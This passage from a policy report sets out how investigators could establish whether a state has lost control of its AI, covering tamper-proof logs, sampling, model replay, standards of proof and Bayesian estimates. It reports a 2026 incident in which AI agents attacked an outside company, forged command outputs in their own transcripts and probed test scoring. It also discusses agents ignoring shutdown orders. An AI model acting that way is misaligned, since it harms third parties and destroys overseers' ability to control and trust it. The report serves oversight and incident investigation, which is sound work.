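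Lawsuits and regulation may also apply to fewer cases than the critics hope. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act probably did not require anyone to report the incident, because the law exempts testing before a product goes on the market. A mandate for State X should therefore explicitly cover models that are still in training or testing.

The critics make a stronger point about how to read transcripts. The panel wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" to help the others. Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's reasoning shows only what text is plausible given its training data and input, and that readers should not infer intentions from it. Investigators should take this seriously, because a sentence such as "I will ignore the order to stop" in a transcript from State X would make headlines whether or not the agent then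 ignored the order.

An agent's written reasoning still has some value as evidence. At OpenAI, investigators could often compare what an agent had written with what it did next. Some agents agreed to risky experiments for the benefit of the group, and several of them then crashed their own runs. The text helped explain the crashes, whether or not it reflected what was happening inside the model. A sensible rule is to use an agent's reasoning as a guide to its actions and base findings on the actions.

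For several days OpenAI's staff were not constraining the agents, which meets part of the panel's definition of loss of control. The independent investigators had agreed not to examine whether staff who knew what was happening could have stopped the agents at once. The evidence supports a finding that the company ran misaligned agents with poor safeguards and failed to notice what they were doing. It does not establish that anyone tried to stop them and failed. Even evidence of a failed attempt would not show whether the US government had lost control, since no ministry, power grid or bank depended on these agents.

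### Rules for an inquiry into State X

The most useful protection would have to be in place before the crisis. Any operator of powerful agents could copy each log entry, as the machine writes it, to a separate store that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Neither the agents nor the engineers who run them should have a password to that store. For state systems, a body outside the ministry that runs them could hold a second copy, encrypted so that the body could not read it.

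If X had no such store, investigators would have to test its transcripts against records its agents could not reach, most obviously the victims' logs. The team could draw 300 connections at random from the logs of the hospitals and banks in the four countries and look for the matching actions in X's transcripts. If they found all 300, they could be 95 percent confident that the transcripts covered at least 99 percent of the connections, because with any larger gap the chance of 300 matches would be below 5 percent (0.99 to the 300th power). This would also catch agents that had never written to a message board. If a transcript entry matched a connection in time but not in content, somebody or something might have altered the transcript entry.

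The investigators, not X, should choose what to sample. They should repeat the test each time X hands over more data, and publish the result. X could dispute a general complaint about missing evidence for months, but would find it harder to dispute a figure that its own engineers could check, as OpenAI's engineers did.

No model from the family under investigation should analyse the evidence. The body would need several models from different developers, but it should not send X's transcripts to those developers' servers, where a foreign company might see military secrets. It could instead run models with downloadable weights on its own isolated machines. Perrigo reports that these are widely seen as three to six months behind the best closed models. That lag is acceptable if it keeps the transcripts secure. If three models each used as much computing as the OpenAI inquiry did, at similar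 prices, the analysis would cost about $1.2 million, which is little for a decision that might lead to sanctions or war.

Agreement between models is less reassuring than agreement between people, because developers train models on much of the same text and the models may miss the same things. Giving them different tasks would help. One could search for signs that a person was directing the agent, another for signs that nobody was, and a third could summarise the same transcripts with instructions that don't mention the dispute. The passages on which the models disagreed would be a good place for people to start reading.

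People should also read the original record behind every finding that the conclusion depends on, including the text before and after the quoted passage. They should check a random sample of the material that the models discarded as unimportant, since a summary doesn't show what was left out. If the models had discarded 100,000 passages, and 5 in a random sample of 500 turned out to matter, there would be about a thousand more that mattered.

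Finally, the investigators need to be able to run the model on isolated machines. At OpenAI, this would have helped settle the dispute between the panel and its critics. Investigators could have repeated the exercises with tasks that had solutions, or without a way to reach other agents, and counted how often the models still attacked outsiders. If the attacks had stopped once the tasks were solvable, the critics' account would look much stronger.

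In State X, the team could give the agent the instructions that the company says it used and run it a thousand times against imitation hospital networks. If the agent never attacked, investigators would have good reason to doubt the company's account and look for other instructions. If it attacked in 30 of the runs, the account would be plausible, though a person could still have ordered the real attack. However, a model may behave differently in an imitation network than in a real one. An incident like OpenAI's would also be expensive to repeat, since the company launched tens of thousands of agents at once and many ran for days.

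## Setting the standard of proof and the pace of reporting

A thousand test runs may make the company's account more or less believable, but the investigators eventually have to stop testing and publish a finding. If they wait until they are nearly certain, the crisis may be over before they report. If they accept much less certainty, they could blame a government for an attack it never ordered, or clear one that did order it.

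### Five standards, from suspicion to proof

Lawyers describe how strong evidence must be with a handful of standards. In this table, each is stricter than the one above it.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Tend to show that something happened or that someone took part | UN commissions on Darfur and Timor-Leste, when identifying suspects |
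| Reasonable grounds to believe | Lead a reasonable, prudent person to believe it | The OPCW's attribution team; UN commissions on Syria and North Korea |
| Balance of probabilities | Make it more likely than not | UN commission on Libya; civil courts in many countries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make it highly probable | US courts, for example before ending a parent's rights over a child |
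| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no reasonable alternative | Criminal courts |

OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explains in its guidance that commissions of inquiry don't establish guilt as courts do, so they don't need the criminal standard of proof. Most have chosen reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds. The legal scholars Aksenova and Bergsmo similarly distinguish criminal trials, which deal only with individual responsibility, from fact-finding missions, whose aims depend on their mandates.

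The labels for standards of proof are imprecise. OHCHR lists the 2010 UN mission on Israel's raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza as using the balance of probabilities. But the mission's members also had to feel "sure of their conclusions", which is close to the test English judges give juries in criminal trials.

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with an obvious number, which is anything above 50 percent. In 1978 a federal judge in New York asked his colleagues to put numbers on the other standards. Their answers ranged from 60 to 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and from 76 to 95 percent for proof beyond reasonable doubt. An 85 percent probability that X had lost control would therefore have met the reasonable doubt standard for some of those judges but not others.

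The OPCW's attribution team uses "reasonable grounds to believe" as its standard of proof. According to al-bab's *Fakes and Fantasies*, the team took this to mean that "an objective observer would reasonably conclude" that someone had committed a violation. The OPCW says international fact-finding bodies have consistently adopted this standard, although the Libya commission is an exception.

A weakness of the reasonable grounds standard is that more than one competing explanation can meet it. The International Criminal Court requires reasonable grounds for an arrest warrant. A lower chamber of the court left genocide out of its warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. In 2010 the appeals judges held that this test demanded too much. By the same reasoning, one team could have reasonable grounds to believe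 that X's AI had escaped, and another that X's generals had sent it.

The OPCW's team dealt with this by also testing the rival explanations. After sarin attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in 2017, for example, it considered whether rebels had blown up an empty government bomb and added chemicals to the wreckage. Munitions specialists found this unrealistic, partly because the fuse had worked normally on impact.

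But officials can overstate the result of such tests. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the Security Council that the Douma evidence had "refuted all other alleged scenarios" (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*). In its report, the team wrote only that it could not obtain concrete information to support the scenarios Syria and others had suggested. A mandate for State X should require investigators to publish how well the evidence fits each explanation, so that nobody has to rely on an official's summary.

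Other bodies have graded their evidence. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which assigned blame for chemical attacks in Syria until 2017, called evidence "sufficient", "substantial" or "overwhelming", and named a culprit only when the evidence was at least "sufficient". In its last report, on the attack at Khan Shaykhun, it wrote that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible, which is not one of the three grades.

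In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a suspected site in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, but it did not say what probability it meant. American intelligence agencies use "very likely" for probabilities of 80 to 95 percent, and the UN's climate panel uses it for 90 percent or more. An 85 percent probability that a state had lost control of its AI would therefore be "very likely" on the agencies' scale but only "likely" on the panel's. An AI body that uses such terms should publish the probability range for each.

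The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for graver charges. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide and "proof at a high level of certainty" that Serbia had failed to prevent it. State X could face similar accusations of ordering the intrusions and of failing to stop them.

The Court was also strict when a state offered evidence to justify using force. In 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its warships in the Gulf. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines. In 2003 the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and, partly for that reason, rejected the American claim of self-defence. A copy of X's model on a hacked server abroad would similarly show whose model it was but not who had sent it.

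### Should graver consequences require stronger proof?

Shany and Schmitt note that the standard of proof depends on why a state is making the accusation. The main argument for this is that mistakes do more harm when the response is harsher. If governments wrongly believe that X has lost control and send engineers to help, they waste some time and money. If they bomb X's data centres instead, they kill people and may start a war over software that X could have switched off. A false finding of lost control would also give an excuse to a government that had ordered the attack.

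The counterargument is that delay can also kill people. Patients can die while a hospital's systems are down, and an agent that is copying itself may be much harder to stop a week later. Governments also don't always wait for investigators, as the United States showed when it struck Syria after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A very strict standard of proof can also reward concealment, because a state can make the standard harder to meet by destroying its logs.

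When a state keeps an AI body out, the body would do better to make a narrower finding than to lower its standard of proof. OHCHR accepts that a commission's choice of standard may depend on the information it has access to. Lowering the standard when evidence is hard to get is practical, but it could mislead readers, because the same words, "the commission finds", would introduce both well-supported and weak conclusions.

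Much of the disagreement about the standard of proof disappears when each decision is considered separately. A hospital can block hostile traffic without knowing whether the state has lost control of its AI, but a government considering an airstrike should be close to certain. The body could serve both by publishing the strength of the evidence for each explanation and leaving governments to decide what that evidence justifies.

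### Working through State X with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a way to update probabilities as evidence arrives. Investigators start with a *prior* for each explanation, the probability they assign it before seeing the evidence. They multiply each prior by the *likelihood*, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. Then they divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

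Suppose a team investigating State X has four explanations and receives three pieces of evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the pieces of evidence are independent given each explanation.

| | Loss of control | Deliberate operation | Hijacked or stolen model | Fault or false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | **10%** | **45%** | **25%** | **20%** |
| Likelihood that activity continues after a public shutdown order | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
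| **Updated probability** | **26%** | **44%** | **24%** | **6%** |
| Likelihood that X cuts power to its own data centres | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Updated probability** | **61%** | **9%** | **29%** | **1%** |
| Likelihood that inside logs show no human instruction | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Updated probability** | **85%** | **1%** | **13%** | **under 1%** |

For the shutdown order, the investigators multiply 0.10 by 0.8 to get 0.08 for loss of control. The same calculation gives 0.135, 0.075 and 0.02 for the other three explanations, and the four results add up to 0.31. Dividing 0.08 by 0.31 gives a 26 percent probability of loss of control.

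At that stage a deliberate operation is still the leading explanation, but its probability is 44 percent, so it is more likely false than true. Calling it "the most likely explanation" in a report would be accurate, but many readers would take it as an accusation.

The power cut shifts the probabilities most, because it is twelve times as likely if X has lost control as if X is attacking on purpose. Once the logs are included, the probability of a deliberate operation falls to about 1 percent, and the main alternative to loss of control is a hijacked or stolen model, at 13 percent. Together, the three pieces of evidence favour loss of control over a deliberate operation by 288 to 1, but over a hijacking or theft by only 16 to 1.

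The investigators should therefore look for an outsider next. If their search had an 80 percent chance of finding traces of one, and it found nothing, the probability of a loss of control would rise to 95 percent. More evidence against the generals would hardly change it.

### How far to trust the 85 percent

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Probability of loss of control |
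|---|---|
| No change | 85% |
| An even chance that the logs are forged to look this way, whichever explanation is true | 71% |
| X planned the attack and prepared a cover story | 52% |
| A fifth explanation that nobody has listed | 75% |
| A prior of 2% for loss of control | 51% |
| A prior of 30% for loss of control | 96% |

The possibility of forgery makes the logs less informative, because forged logs would look the same under every explanation. If there is an even chance that the logs were forged, the probability of seeing such logs rises from 0.1 to 0.55 for a deliberate operation, but only from 0.9 to 0.95 for a loss of control.

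The AI itself might forge evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had faked the recorded results of commands in at least 30 runs by the end of 9 July, a day after the agents set up their main message board. Two days later, agents could replace a command's real output completely. The investigators didn't learn that some of these fakes had worked until their third visit, in mid-August. All the fakes they found were small tests, but a team that reported in early August would have relied on transcripts without knowing that agents had altered some of them.

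A cover story is a bigger problem because it breaks the assumption of independence. If X's generals planned to blame a runaway AI, they would issue a fake shutdown order, cut the power somewhere that didn't matter and prepare suitable logs. Seeing the fake order fail should therefore make the other two pieces of evidence much less surprising. In the table, the likelihoods under a deliberate operation rise to 0.3 for the power cut and 0.8 for the logs, and the probability of a loss of control falls to about 50%. The investigators should put most weight on evidence that X couldn't have arranged, such as a neighbour's electricity readings or a log on a foreign server.

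The true explanation may also be missing from the list. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model had powered the agents that broke into its systems. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model with downloadable weights. Most of the agents turned out to be running on an internal research model that OpenAI was testing. To allow for such surprises, the table gives "something else" a prior of 5 percent and a likelihood of 0.5 for each piece of evidence.

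The last two rows show how governments could accept all the evidence and still disagree. A government would end up at 51 percent if it had thought a loss of control very unlikely beforehand, and at 96 percent if it had long expected one. The investigators can't settle this disagreement, but they can publish their likelihoods and the reasons for them so that each government can apply its own prior.

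The likelihoods are judgements, because too few states have lost control of their AI to calculate how often they cut the power. The body should publish them as ranges so that they don't look more precise than they are. Investigators make the same judgements less openly when they write "reasonable grounds". If they publish 0.05 as the chance that an attacker would cut its own power, X's rivals can argue that the true figure is 0.3, and everyone can see how much the change would affect the conclusion.

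### How sure governments should be before they act

Governments can work out how sure they need to be by comparing the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Let *p* be the probability that X has lost control, *F* the harm from acting on a false finding, and *M* the harm from missing a real loss of control, counting only what action would have prevented.

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger, which is the case when:

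*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. That ratio might apply to a confidential warning to other governments, which the 10 percent prior would already justify. Wrongly cutting X off from foreign networks might do two-thirds as much harm as a miss, which gives a threshold of 40 percent. The evidence passes that threshold after the power cut. If bombing a data centre on a false finding would do 99 times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 99 percent, which the evidence in the example never reaches.

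OpenAI's staff faced a small version of this decision. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network during a cybersecurity test. The responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in a later run of the same test attacked Hugging Face. Pausing a test does far less harm than an intrusion at another company, so even a modest suspicion would have justified a pause. The responders may have been judging how likely serious trouble was, but it would have been more useful to consider how little a pause would disrupt their work.

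*M* covers only the harm that the action would prevent. Bombing a data centre would not stop copies of the agent abroad, so most of the harm might happen anyway. If *M* included all the harm of human extinction, the threshold would fall almost to zero, and any rumour about X would justify an attack. *F* should include the harm of a war with a nuclear-armed X, which could be just as catastrophic.

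The relevant probability also depends on the action governments are considering. Sending engineers to help X shut down its machines would be useful whether the cause was a loss of control, a hijacking or a fault. After the power cut, the combined probability of these three causes is 91 percent, although loss of control alone is at 61 percent. Governments could therefore offer help well before they agreed on a cause.

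The formula leaves out a third choice, which is to wait for more evidence. Waiting makes sense when the missing evidence could change the decision and the harm in the meantime is small. If the harm is growing, the threshold falls. Suppose trade restrictions would cost four times as much if the finding were false as they would save if it were true. Governments would then need to be 80 percent sure of the finding before imposing them. If the intrusions spread until the potential saving equalled the potential cost, 50 percent would be enough.

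Investigators shouldn't decide how much harm a wrong finding would do, because they don't choose the response. Governments should agree in advance on the level of confidence each measure requires. Otherwise, a government that had already decided to strike X could choose whatever estimate of harm supported its decision.

### How long earlier findings took

| Event | First published conclusion | Later or fuller finding |
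|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the Dair Alzour building, 6 September 2007 | 3 years 8 months: IAEA calls it "very likely" a reactor | About 19 years: IAEA establishes that Syria failed to report a reactor |
| Khan Shaykhun attack, 4 April 2017 | 86 days: OPCW finds that someone used sarin | 205 days: Joint Investigative Mechanism blames the Syrian government |
| Salisbury poisoning, 4 March 2018 | 8 days: Britain identifies the nerve agent and calls Russian responsibility "highly likely" | 39 days: OPCW confirms the nerve agent but names no culprit |
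| Douma attack, 7 April 2018 | 328 days: OPCW finds reasonable grounds for the use of a toxic chemical | 4 years 9 months: OPCW's attribution team blames the Syrian air force |
| Hugging Face intrusion, from 11 July 2026 | 5 days: Hugging Face reports an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | 46 days: outside investigators describe the agents' behaviour |

The long delays had different causes. For Douma, the OPCW first had to create an attribution team, which took up other cases before that one. At Dair Alzour, the inspectors mostly lacked access. A standing AI body could avoid the first kind of delay but not the second.

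The Hugging Face case moved quickly because OpenAI, the company responsible, came forward. But when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it did so as a customer worried about its data. It didn't realise the agents were its own until 20 July. State X might be just as unaware at first, so its early denials wouldn't necessarily be lies.

An AI body could report in three stages, with a stricter standard at each: an early alert on reasonable suspicion, an interim finding on the balance of probabilities, and a full attribution on clear and convincing evidence. A full attribution that accuses X's government of ordering the attack should require the "fully conclusive" evidence that the International Court of Justice asks for. Every alert and interim finding should include the date of the next report, so that X doesn't remain under suspicion indefinitely.

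### What the body could say after 72 hours

After three days the body would probably have the victims' logs and some network records, but nothing from inside X. It could say that the intrusions in the four countries were connected, that an AI agent had probably carried them out, and that the traffic had come through data centres in X. It should add that it does not know whether anyone was directing the agent, or who. It could also give hospitals and banks the technical details they needed to block the intruder, and send X a short list of questions.

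The phrase "loss of control" should not appear in the alert except as one of several open explanations. Many governments would read no further.

Hugging Face's disclosure shows that this much is possible. The company published it three days after shutting the agents out. It used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a downloadable model on its own machines. An AI body should have such a model installed and tested before a crisis.

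### What it could say after 30 days

Even with full cooperation, a month may be too short to reach confident conclusions. Wijk and colleagues submitted their first draft on 1 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, and wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. In a second draft on 7 August, they warned that they could be missing important events, because their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity.

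Early findings about motive are especially risky. In its preliminary findings of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) correctly named its own models as the attackers, but said they were trying to get the solutions to their test. The outside investigators later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's statement was still worth publishing because the public learned from it who was responsible.

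If X had opened its records within the first few days, the interim finding could identify the system, date the shutdown orders and report whether they had worked. It might state, on the balance of probabilities, that from the fourth day to the ninth X's operators had been unable to stop the agent. It should leave open why the agent acted as it did, and probably also who launched it.

If X refused entry, the body might be able to identify the model from a copy abroad and describe the emergency measures outsiders had seen. It could give a range for each explanation, such as 40 to 70 percent for a loss of control, and list the records that would narrow that range. A range that crosses 50 percent doesn't meet the interim standard, so the report should say that the body had made no finding on whether X had lost control.

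In either case, the body will have to correct some of what it publishes. On 28 and 29 July, OpenAI added dated updates to its statement above the original text. In one, it explained that the "pre-release" model in the original was a research prototype it had never intended to release. An AI body should also date its corrections and keep the original text. It should send each correction to every government that received the original, because some may have acted on it.

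### What it could say after a year

With a year and good access, investigators could check the logs against the victims' records, run the model, watch X stop it and interview the people who gave the orders. They might then be able to make a full attribution, covering each period separately. For example, they could find that a company in X launched the agent on the first day, that nobody directed it after the third, that ministers learned of it on the fifth, and that they couldn't stop it until the twentieth. The investigators might have clear and convincing evidence for some of these dates and only reasonable suspicion for others, and they should state which standard each date meets.

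Without access, a year may not be enough. The body should still publish at the deadline and keep the case open, as the IAEA in effect did with Dair Alzour. If X had wiped its logs and refused every visit, the report after a year might add little to the one after 30 days.
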